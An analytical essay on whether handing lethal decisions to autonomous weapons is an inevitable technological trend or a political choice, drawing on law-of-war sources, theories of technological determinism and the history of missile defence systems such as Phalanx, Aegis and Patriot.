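# Machine authority in war as a technological trend or a political choice

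## What it means to hand moral authority to a machine

Machine authority in war loosely means letting weapons and software make decisions that soldiers and commanders used to make, above all what to attack. Landmines have long exploded under whoever steps on them, and armed forces have for decades fielded defences that fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order. More recently, machines have been given such decisions for other targets and in other places. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, lists the trends in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, and "loitering" munitions that circle until they find something to hit. People disagree about why armed forces are giving machines more authority and whether they should.

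### One strike, step by step

Military planners divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses these steps to examine where in an attack a weapon acts autonomously.

A drone above a road behind the front detects a warm, box-shaped object. An analyst watching the video or an image classifier could flag it. The object must then be identified and located. Radar measures its speed at 45 miles an hour and the camera at 38, so an operator or a program must decide whether there is one vehicle or two. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives resolving this mismatch as an example of work that an AI agent could take over. A person or software then tracks the vehicle by keeping a sensor on it as it moves.

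The next step is targeting, which means judging whether the truck is carrying troops or a family, what else is near the road, and whether the truck is worth a missile. An officer may make these judgments while she watches the truck, or she may have made them in general terms the day before, when she set a weapon to attack trucks of that shape in that valley. Then either a person presses a button to attack, or the weapon's seeker finds a match and the weapon dives. Afterwards, a person or a program assesses the wreck and either reports a hit or calls for a second strike.

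Which step the machine takes matters a good deal. Lundgren and Wood worry much less about software that follows a truck after a person has identified it than about software that finds the truck and leaves a person to follow it. People still make two decisions outside the six steps, choosing which pattern counts as a target and switching the weapon on.

### Selecting, judging and answering

Three parts of this strike can be separated. Performing the selection means picking out this truck from everything else on the road. The final judgement is that hitting the truck is justified, and moral authority is the standing to make that judgement. Answering for the result means being the one whom a court, a superior or the driver's family can hold to account.

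A soldier with a rifle usually selects the target, judges whether to attack it and answers for the outcome. A mine separates these tasks in time, because the fuse selects the target, perhaps years after a person judged, or failed to judge, that the spot was suitable. An operator who approves whatever a computer proposes formally has the final judgement but barely exercises it, yet she will answer for the outcome. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) warns that in this last arrangement the human becomes the scapegoat for faults in the design. It allows machines to carry out moral decisions that humans have "premade", so long as the machines make none of their own.

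That allowance rests on a stronger view, that a machine can carry out a selection but cannot exercise judgement. Lundgren and Wood say that people make choices, whereas machines only execute processes. In one place they add "so far", but in another they treat the matter as settled. A later machine could overturn the qualified claim, which is only about today's machines, but the claim that no machine could ever make choices needs an argument about what judgement is.

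Lawyers reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In the ICRC's view, a human always decides to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, because legal duties fall on the people who plan and decide. Diplomats in the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have included much the same position in drafts for a possible agreement. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members proceed by consensus. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they provisionally agreed that the law of war binds states, warring parties and individuals, "not machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

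If this is right, "shift" is a poor word for what is happening, because the machine does not start judging when the officer stops. She has abdicated her authority, and nothing has taken it over. Much public language implies instead that the machine decides. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), for example, describes weapons "making kill–no–kill decisions". A speaker at the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) separated three fears that such language conflates: that machines have their own ideas of whom to harm, that humans have no part in the decision, and that machines have too little information to be accurate. Anyone who accepts the abdication view will drop the fear of machines having their own ideas, at least for present machines, and keep the fear of humans having no part in the decision.

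The view that a human always decides is easier to defend as law than as a description of events. The ICRC itself grants that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. In the example, the officer judged that weapons may hit trucks of this shape in this valley, but she never considered whether to hit this particular truck at ten past four. One can argue that her general judgement covered the case, or that nobody judged it at all. Either way, a human decided on the attack as a whole, but we learn rather little from that about the particular death. How much authority she has given up depends on how much her general judgement left open. An officer who releases a weapon for an hour against one known type of warship in an empty stretch of sea leaves little open, while one who releases it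 over a town leaves nearly everything open.

### The vocabulary, and why states fight over it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the ICRC's account, sensors trigger the attack when something matches a "target profile", such as a type of vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, or speed and direction. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition excludes a missile that only steers itself or locks on to a target a person has picked.

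A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The ICRC's definition also excludes these systems, but only because a person approves the targets. Davidovic gives a reason to doubt that this approval is enough to justify the distinction. She imagines a commander telling an agent built on a large language model, in ordinary words, that a hostage is on one of several trucks, and asking it to find the right one. The agent then picks the sensors, resolves conflicts between their readings and decides when it has enough evidence. A person may still approve what follows, but the software has taken over the initiative and the interpretation, and Davidovic argues that the remaining human judgement has too little effect to count as control. She admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

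Pre-authorisation is a human decision, made before any target appears, that a system may attack whatever meets stated conditions. It is a form of delegation, which means letting a system decide, within limits set beforehand, something a person would otherwise decide. Even archery involved something similar, since any projectile leaves a gap between the decision and the effect. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes an arrow with stabilisers that steer it back to the path its archer chose. No human controls it in flight, yet it still carries out human intent. But the moral situation can change during the gap, and a circling munition stretches the gap from seconds to hours. The ICRC therefore dates the attack from the moment of activation and concludes that whoever switches the weapon on must assess in advance every strike it could make, throughout the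 area and for the whole time it is active.

People also sort weapons by where the human stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can only stop one, and a person out of the loop can do neither. These labels are useful, but they describe only formal powers. A supervisor who is formally on the loop is effectively out of it if the weapon fires faster than she can react. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes American diplomats who argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, while automation can put human judgement into effect. The argument suits a government that wants to automate, but the point about reflexive approval holds whoever makes it.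 The loop labels cover only what the paper calls direct control, such as the power to override a machine. They leave out indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in how the system performs.

States do not agree on how to define autonomous weapons, and they have reasons not to. The US Department of Defense uses roughly the definition given above, which includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and "engages" them with messages. Britain's defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". That let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry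 has since softened the wording.

Scholars' definitions can also favor one side of the debate. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states, and perhaps its own operating rules, in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could adequately test such a weapon, so using it would be illegal from the start and the definition would settle the debate. The objection is only partly fair, because Taddeo and Blanchard make the rewriting of rules optional, and plenty of ordinary software changes its internal states. Their definition also allows an autonomous weapon to have a person in the loop, unlike the American definition, which excludes weapons that must wait for approval of each target.

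Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons disagree about how to define them, down to single verbs. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that one of the most debated issues in September 2025 was whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". Each added verb is another thing a weapon must do unaided before any rule applies to it. The draft of December 2025 included "identify", but it also specified that a weapon does not escape the definition because an operator set the target's parameters, or because it can be used without killing. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments not to narrow the definition. Lundgren and Wood quote the wording from the September session, which covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results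 in loss of life". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported a rights group's complaint that the definition appeared watered down. Lundgren and Wood think it is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

The meaning of "human control" is no more settled. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said at the same session that the text's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

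### What the law asks people to judge

International humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, places three basic duties on those who plan or launch an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

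Some of this work is recognizing whether a thing fits a description, and some is evaluating what it means in the situation and how much it matters.

Distinguishing lawful targets from protected ones takes both recognition and judgment. A type of enemy submarine has a sonar signature that a merchant ship is unlikely to match, and the ICRC accepts that such "military objectives by nature" (tanks, warships, military radars) are comparatively stable and easy to tell apart. But destroying them must also offer a definite military advantage at the time, which can't be judged from appearance alone, since a tank in a museum looks like any other tank. A hotel is a lawful target only while it houses troops, and a bridge perhaps only when the enemy is about to cross it. Recognition is even less adequate for people. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the other side loses his protection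 for as long as he takes part, but he keeps it if he steals them to sell, and the two thefts would look the same on camera. States don't even agree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk.

Proportionality is almost entirely a matter of evaluation. Software might well estimate how many people are near the truck, but deciding whether their deaths would be "excessive" means comparing lives with military advantage. The two share no unit, and the advantage changes with the wider battle. Precaution involves both recognition and evaluation. Noticing that a bus has entered the area is recognition, but deciding which precautions are "feasible" is evaluation, because the word means practicable in all the circumstances, humanitarian as well as military, and somebody has to weigh those. The ICRC adds that instructions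 issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, which poses a difficulty for any scheme that relies on pre-authorisation alone.

On this argument, a person can still evaluate an attack in advance, rather than at the last second, if the relevant facts won't change in the meantime. Most of the limits that the ICRC wants (only objects military by nature, no civilians present, short periods, small areas) make those facts less likely to change. Its case is strongest against fixed target profiles, which cannot recognize a gesture of surrender. Whether a more capable machine could evaluate well is a separate and harder question.

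### Whether it can be stopped, and whether it is right

Evidence about radars, budgets and rivals can help explain why armed forces hand more of a strike over to machines. It cannot show by itself that the result is acceptable, because whether people should keep the final judgement is a normative question.

The two questions are connected in one way. Philosophers widely, though not universally, accept the principle that "ought implies can", usually traced to Kant, which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If technological determinists are right that military technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt, then no government can prevent the shift to machine authority, and any duty to prevent it lapses or shrinks to a duty to try.

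If machine authority in war were inevitable, that would excuse people only for failing to stop it. It would not make the practice right, just as an earthquake is still bad even if nobody could have prevented it. People would still have other duties, such as limiting the harm and not speeding its adoption.

A state facing an armed rival may be unable to hold back alone even if the two could hold back together, and a course of action with serious disadvantages is still possible. Davidovic's argument shows how easily these distinctions are overlooked. She concludes that some uses of AI agents in lethal operations cannot be justified under present or foreseeable conditions, then rejects a ban as unrealistic and turns to the next best remedy. She rightly does not let her doubts about a ban change her judgment of the practice. But "unrealistic" here is presumably a forecast of what governments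 will agree to, and governments are the parties whose duty is in question. Their unwillingness may be a good reason for a scholar to propose something more modest, though it does not show that they are unable to act.

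## The claim that technology drives military automation

Governments that let their armed forces hand decisions to machines have not neglected a duty if no government could prevent it. Many military writers assume that none could. Gordon Cooke (2019), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Army's Acquisition Support Center, calls the arrival of AI on the battlefield "guaranteed". Gary Brown (2016), in *Out of the Loop*, thinks that opposing autonomous weapons is "not especially useful", because they already exist and armed forces will keep developing and using them "whether we like it or not". Brown adds that machines might do the job better than people, but that would be a reason to choose them, not a reason to think them inevitable.

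Explanations of why nobody could stop military automation come from older literature on technology in general and from a 2001 article by Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel.

### Two general theories

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, set out the most pessimistic version of this claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant every method that people have rationally developed for efficiency, so a staff procedure counts as much as an engine. He argued that once people can measure the results of two methods, they have no real choice but the more efficient one, because anyone who prefers the other falls behind. He also argued that techniques create problems that only more technique can solve, so the system grows without anyone steering it. Faster bombers, for instance, require faster gunsights.

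Ellul was less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. In a foreword for American readers, he explained that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, which they might not do. His argument also overlooks that somebody must decide how to measure efficiency before the most efficient method can be chosen automatically. A weapon that attacks without waiting for approval will probably look better than one that waits if a commander counts only trucks destroyed per hour, but it may not if she also counts civilian deaths.

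In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists, and divided it into two claims. The first is that technology advances in a more or less fixed order. As evidence, Heilbroner pointed out that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that inventions seldom leap far beyond existing knowledge, and that experts can predict fairly well what will come next. The second is that a given technology imposes a pattern of social relations. A steam-mill, for example, needs a factory, and a factory needs foremen and a workforce with certain skills.

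Only the claim about social relations bears directly on machine authority. Even if every country with enough engineers would eventually build software that recognises trucks, it would still be an open question whether an army with that software had to let it choose which trucks to attack, and simultaneous invention is not evidence either way.

Heilbroner also limited his thesis to a particular period. He concluded that determinism best describes societies in which the market has freed technical change but the public bodies that might guide it are still rudimentary. Weapons fit this description only in part. Within a country, the state is usually the main customer, and it can specify what it wants and cancel what it does not. But no one is in charge between countries, so their competition resembles the undirected competition Heilbroner described.

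### Adams's argument, premise by premise

Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, applied this kind of reasoning to war in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly. The coming weapons, he wrote, would be "too fast, too small, too numerous", and would make the battlefield too complex for people to direct. With the assumptions it depends on written out, his argument goes like this:

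1. Future weapons will act faster than people can follow. This premise is technical.
2. They will be too small and too numerous for people to direct one by one. This is technical in part, but how many weapons each operator must handle is a matter of staffing.
3. The weapons and their sensors will produce more information than people can absorb. This too is technical only in part, because somebody decides how many sensors to buy and where to send their output.
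4. Armed forces will buy such weapons and send them into such settings. This assumes a policy.
5. Where people cannot keep up, commanders will let the weapon act, and will not hold it back, slow the operation or give it a narrower task. This assumes a policy.
6. No state can afford to decide otherwise, either alone or by agreement with others. This is a claim about politics.
7. So people will become supervisors who step in only when something malfunctions, whether or not they want that role.

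Even if people cannot direct these weapons, Adams's "probably are unable to avoid" follows only if one also accepts the assumptions about what governments and commanders will do. Cars, for example, can go faster than most drivers can safely steer them, and governments have usually responded by setting speed limits.

The premise about speed also holds in fewer cases than it seems. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, describes a system in Iraq and Afghanistan that shot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds without a human command. People have very little time to decide while such a round is in flight. But using a fast weapon does not always require a fast decision, and a commander can think for an hour before launching a very fast missile at a parked truck. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes a similar distinction. It calls the human "the limitation" only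 for a specific class of decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and it expressly declines to make a general case for autonomy.

Peter W. Singer, an American analyst of military robotics, gives an example of a technical finding and a budget together creating pressure for autonomy. The US Army's plan for its Future Combat Systems programme had two soldiers jointly supervising ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. Such ratios were meant to save on personnel. Researchers were meanwhile finding that operators who controlled two drones at once performed about 50% worse on average than operators who controlled one, and a NATO study called the aim of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". An army could respond to such results by training more operators or buying fewer robots. Singer reports that the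 difficulty of controlling many machines led instead to a push for more autonomy. Human attention is limited, but this became an argument for autonomy only because the planners had already fixed the number of soldiers. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, so even the purchase that Adams takes for granted could be reversed.

Some writers take the machine's speed as given when they frame the question. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, examines the common belief that people and machines together will outperform either alone, and the possibility that adding people to "machine-speed decision systems" might compromise how the systems function. It may well do so, but putting the question this way assumes that the system's speed is settled and the person is the addition. An officer who started from the need for a considered judgement would ask how fast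 the system could run without impairing that judgement.

Singer is at his best on how commanders come to let weapons act on their own. They begin with an absolute rule that a human will always be in the loop. Then they allow an exception for when an enemy cuts the radio link. They add another for return fire, because a sniper may escape while an operator decides, and because people object less to firing back than to firing first. In 2006 a safety group in the office of the US defence secretary discussed letting armed autonomous systems destroy hostile weapons but not "suspected combatants", which Singer took to mean shooting at tanks and jeeps but not at the people inside. Each exception seems a small step from the last, and as the machines build up a record of reliability, people trust them with more.

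This description is persuasive, but an officer or official decides every step in it. One of Singer's examples even counts against inevitability. Manufacturers had already built devices that automatically find a sniper and put a laser on him, and a US officer remarked that nothing technical prevented anyone from replacing the laser with a bullet. The capability existed, but the armed forces had not yet joined it to a gun. Singer ends with a special operations officer who calls the whole development inevitable. Just before that, Singer himself explains it by interests and power when he writes that armed robots "simply make too much sense to the people that matter".

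### People who prefer the machine's judgement

Adams's commanders give way because they cannot keep up. Another group of writers feared that people would give way even with time to spare.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), worked on automatic gun-aiming during the Second World War. In 1960 he warned against using a "mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". His worry, much like Adams's, was about speed. In *On the new demise of ethics*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz points to two other dangers Wiener named in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Some people might use the logic of such machines to control others, and people in general might come to think it better to leave hard moral decisions to "machine authority". The second danger does not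 depend on the machine being fast or good.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about technology and the atomic bomb, tried to explain why people would want to defer to machines. According to Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Anders argued that manufacturers keep improving their products, while people are born with much the same capacities as their ancestors. People notice the difference and feel ashamed of it, and he called this "Promethean shame". They start to judge themselves by standards on which machines do well, such as speed and freedom from error, find themselves inferior, and look to the machine for answers and absolution. In 1956 Anders called computers that advise on decisions "electronic conscience automatons", and he pictured the human standing beside one, washing his hands, relieved and triumphant.

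Schwarz also claims that moral judgement is a skill that takes practice, time and some acquaintance with the situation. Software that presents operators with a stream of possible targets, on a screen that prompts them to act, leaves little room for any of these. In her account, operators come to treat speed and optimisation as the measure of a good decision, and get worse at the kind of judgement that the machine cannot supply. The handover would then be self-reinforcing, since people who have lost the skill have more reason to defer to the machine.

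The evidence for this is suggestive but thin on military interfaces, where it matters most, and Schwarz grants that they need more research. She relies on studies of commercial screens and video games, and on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. She compares the effect to the red badge on a phone that trains its owner to look. Some findings about drone crews complicate the picture of numbed operators. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, notes that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they watch, and that many suffer lasting psychological harm like that seen in traditional combat. These pilots are only a partial counterexample, because they watched for long periods and took part in the decision, while Schwarz fears systems that shorten the watching and do most of the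 deciding.

If Anders and Schwarz are right, the pressure to hand over judgement is wider than Adams thought, because it would operate in a quiet headquarters as well as under missile attack. It is also less like a law of nature, although Anders can be read as a determinist because he wrote of machines as though they had a drive to expand. Schwarz is harder to classify as one. She describes the algorithmic future of war as "ostensibly inevitable", and she asks for tighter restrictions on violence and for military staff who habitually see people as people, which would be pointless if humans had no control over the outcome.

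### What determinism gets wrong, and what it gets right

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in 1990 that the word "determinism" covers several different ideas. In the strict kind, which he called nomological, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what society does next, whatever people want. In a looser, "normative" kind, people have let efficiency override their other standards, so technology seems to run itself. In accounts based on unintended consequences, people choose freely but fail to foresee where their choices lead. Bimber thought only the strict kind should be called determinism.

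Bimber's distinction sorts the military arguments rather well. Ellul's efficient methods and Schwarz's deskilled operators belong with the normative accounts, while Singer's chain of exceptions is mostly an account of unintended consequences. Adams's conclusion sounds strictly determinist, but his argument depends on assumptions about what commanders and governments prefer. Sorting them this way does not make any of these pressures weaker, and a belief that everyone in a defence ministry shares may be very hard to change. The distinction does affect what one would try, because ministries sometimes change their rules but cannot change laws of nature.

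The opposite view, called social shaping, is that interests, institutions and politics decide which technologies people build and how they use them. Its most useful military case is Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. MacKenzie, a sociologist, found that it took a great deal of organised effort to make each new generation of missiles land closer to its target, though observers had taken these decades of improvement for the natural course of the technology. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology promoted ever better gyroscopes and looked for sponsors who wanted them. The same basic technology developed differently depending on what its buyers wanted. The US Air Force wanted to hit Soviet missile silos, which required precision. The Navy, whose early submarine missiles threatened cities, at first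 needed much less of it. Firms that built related navigation systems for airliners reached an accuracy that satisfied their customers and then competed on reliability and cost.

MacKenzie also held that a technological trajectory is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officials expect an improvement, so they put money and careers into it, and it arrives. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls AI "the natural next step" in a line of precision weapons that goes back to experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. That line is real, but armed forces paid for every stage of it, and an official who believes the next stage is natural is less likely to ask whether to pay for it. Cooke's word "guaranteed" has the same effect on a reader who controls a budget.

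A determinist can fairly answer that Soviet missiles also became much more accurate eventually, through different institutions and designs. MacKenzie's history explains how and when missiles became more accurate better than it explains why both sides reached similar accuracy. It also offers a method for studying whether people delegate the decision to fire, but its subject is accuracy and it doesn't answer that separate question.

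Langdon Winner conceded more to the determinists. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) he argued that a design can settle a political question for as long as the object lasts. His best-known example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had ordered to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors. Later scholars have disputed that story, but the general point does not depend on it. If engineers build a munition that cannot receive a stop order, no commander who uses it can be on the loop, whatever her government's policy. Winner also thought that some technologies all but require a certain kind of politics. His example was the atomic bomb, which he said needs a strict chain of command. If he was right, one of the most dangerous weapons ever made pushed states towards closer human control, contrary to what Adams's reasoning would suggest.

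The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two camps. He argued that society shapes a technical system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as money, skills and organisations gather round it. He called this technological momentum. One of his cases was the German chemical firm BASF, which built high-pressure plants and trained specialists to make nitrates during the First World War. When the war ended, BASF needed new uses for both. It turned to methanol, and then to making petrol from coal, which was costly. By 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it made a supply agreement with Hitler's government. Chemistry did not compel the firm to take this course, but the course became harder to abandon each year.

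Of these ideas, momentum seems to best explain why military automation can feel inevitable to those inside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that securing a human role becomes steadily harder as procurement commitments deepen. Johnson mentions a similar psychological effect, in which decision-makers are more willing to use a capability because they have spent time and money acquiring it. Hughes thought a large enough shock could break momentum, as when the oil crisis of the 1970s forced American carmakers to change their designs. The practical lesson is that automation is easier to refuse early.

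### Irreversible, or a choice?

Johnson considers the military use of AI irreversible, but he does not think this settles who decides. A little over a year into the war in Ukraine, he made what sounds like the firmest recent statement on the determinist side, calling the drive to combine AI with military capabilities "irreversible and exponential". He gives no measurement for either word. In the next sentence, he says that the effects on the people involved are not "pre-determined", and he goes on to call automating the decision-making cycle a bad idea. He recommends limiting the authority that commanders give to AI systems, although he doubts that anyone can wholly avoid the problem of software becoming a commander in all but name.

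Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that any gap in accountability comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who answers for a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could be trusted without her. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain targets within set limits has likewise delegated the execution but is still responsible.

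Filler does not oppose automation. He says that fear of capable rivals is driving armed forces towards speed, and he accepts that people will often be unable to react at the moment of attack. Responsibility then moves "upstream", to whoever writes the limits. He can therefore accept nearly all of Adams's technical premises and still reject the conclusion. The weak point in his argument is the word "negligent". If an institution drifts into a gap that nobody intended, calling the result a choice usefully identifies whom to blame, but it does not explain how the drift happened or show that it would have been easy to stop.

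In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's interview *What are the implications of new and emerging technologies, including AI*, robotics entrepreneur Ryan Gariepy is asked whether the pressure to take humans out of the loop will be irresistible. He replies that the pressure will never go away, but that people can still choose together how they fight. As an answer to determinism, this mostly restates the disagreement.

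Past forecasts are some help in judging this claim. Andrew Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, points out that analysts were already predicting in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat. The US Navy and Air Force then flew early versions of the F-4 fighter with no built-in gun because they expected guided missiles to decide air battles. The missiles did poorly over Vietnam, so the Air Force put a gun into a later version and the Navy opened a school to teach close combat. Singer cites a 2005 US Joint Forces Command report suggesting that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. That period has passed, and in her later essay Schwarz writes only that reports of AI-enabled autonomous weapons in the field "are beginning to proliferate", which is well short of a norm. But these predictions could still come true later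 than expected, and the failings of 1960s missiles are weak evidence about software that is improving quickly.

### Three tests

Quotations will not settle the dispute, since each side can always find another officer. History might, if one asks it the right things.

If two states had comparable sensors, computers and weapons, but only one let machines attack unaided, then technology alone did not determine the outcome, and strict determinism fails in that case. This would not show that every state is free to hold back. A country with friendly neighbours can hold back where a threatened one perhaps cannot, and some differences exist only because one state is slower to automate. If all the states chose alike, that would be weaker evidence for determinism than it looks, because allies buy from the same firms and copy one another's doctrine. Similar choices by rivals with very different institutions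 would be stronger evidence.

To test whether delegation followed automatically once machines were capable, one can compare the date when a machine could do a task with the date when commanders let it. A long interval suggests that something besides capability delayed delegation, as with the sniper-detection system that nobody had yet connected to a gun. The reason need not have been moral. A device that works on a test range may fail in smoke and rain, in which case the capability had not really arrived. Armed forces have also delegated too early. They laid mines whose fuses could not distinguish a soldier from a child, so they were not waiting for machines to judge well. A very short interval would prove little either way, since armed forces order most weapons for a purpose and may have decided to delegate years before engineers delivered them.

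A single genuine case of a state taking authority back from a machine would refute the claim that delegation is irreversible in principle. How much more it showed would depend on what the state gave up. Any determinist can accept that a state might withdraw a weapon that disappointed its users, as the early missiles did over Vietnam, or replace one automatic system with a better one. The telling case would be a state that gave up a machine that worked, and that it still had a use for, because it objected to what the machine was deciding. Even then, a promise that a government keeps in peacetime might not survive a war it was losing. A record with no reversals would fit both strict determinism and Hughes's theory of momentum. But on Hughes's account reversals should happen, mostly while a system is young or just after a shock, whereas strict determinism rules them out at any time.

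## Air and missile defence, where people are too slow

Adams's claim that weapons are too fast for people comes closest to being literally true in the defence of ships and bases against missiles. The defender does not choose when the attack begins, and the curve of the earth limits how early anyone can detect it. Armed forces have let machines fire on their own for this task for more than forty years. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind.

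### How many seconds are left

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile flying low over the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until it is quite close. In a normal atmosphere, which bends the waves slightly downwards, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect an object is about 4.12 times the sum of two square roots, those of the radar's height and the object's height in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it:

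4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 95 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes about 33.

The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the radar needs four seconds to confirm that a faint echo is a real object coming towards the ship. The system must then identify the object and fire at it. Bode and Watts cite reported response times of around six seconds for several short-range systems in automatic mode, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. Suppose also that the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 700 metres per second.

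| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from horizon to ship | 95 s | 33 s |
| Last 5 km, too close to use | −17 s | −6 s |
| Confirming the detection | −4 s | −4 s |
| Identification and launch | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −7 s | −7 s |
| Left for a person | 61 s | 10 s |

The allowances are round figures, and real ones differ from ship to ship. But with a minute, an officer can look at a screen, ask a question and refuse. In ten seconds, the officer can press a button but can hardly find out whether to press it. If the captain wants to intercept at 10 kilometres, to leave room for a second shot, the officer has a little over half a minute against the slower missile. Against the faster one, even the machine acting alone is too late. Several missiles arriving together would make these problems worse.

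Some of this shortage of time depends on what a navy buys, because a higher radar has a more distant horizon. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a range of about 235 kilometres, or more than four and a half minutes' warning of the faster missile. But such aircraft are expensive and cannot always be overhead, and a small missile is hard to pick out against the waves at that distance. A captain whose ship is alone when the missile appears has only the seconds shown in the table.

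### From SAGE to Patriot

In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected gunners' aim for the target's movement, but the gunners still tracked the aircraft by hand and decided when to fire.

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, automated much more of the work. The US Air Force began operating this network in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Its computers combined reports from distant radars, calculated courses for fighters to intercept intruders, and could send steering commands directly to a fighter's autopilot. Officers at the consoles still identified the aircraft and decided what to send against them. Bombers took hours to arrive, so the Air Force could leave the decision to attack with people.

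Anti-ship missiles took that time away. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and navies concluded that their defences reacted too slowly. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a radar and a rapid-fire gun on a single mount, which entered service around 1980. In manual mode, an operator authorises each firing. Switching to automatic mode is a clear case of pre-authorisation, because Phalanx then detects, tracks and shoots at anything that meets the conditions its crew has set, and the operator can only stop it.

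Aegis, which the US Navy developed over the same period, links a powerful radar to computers and longer-range missiles, and can track over a hundred objects at once. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) describes modes ranging from "semi-automatic", in which a human operator controls decisions about lethal force, to "casualty", which assumes that the crew is incapacitated and lets the system defend the ship alone. The captain is responsible for choosing the mode and approving the rules about range, speed, height and identity on which the computers may act. In the less automatic modes, a launch takes several human actions. Aboard one Aegis cruiser in 1988, an officer ordered the engagement, an operator pressed a button marked "firing authorize" and the captain turned a key. In the automatic modes, the crew can still order the system to hold fire if they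 notice a mistake in time.

Patriot is the US Army's land-based counterpart. The Army built it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to also hit ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its software classifies and ranks what the radar detects, and an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, it launches at anything that meets its criteria for a threat unless the operator forbids it. Senior commanders issue standing orders on which mode a battery may use against each kind of target, and the officer at the console sets the mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, considers ballistic missile engagements "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation". Bode and Watts quote him, but their conclusion is less accepting of automation than his remark alone would suggest.

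### Iran Air 655

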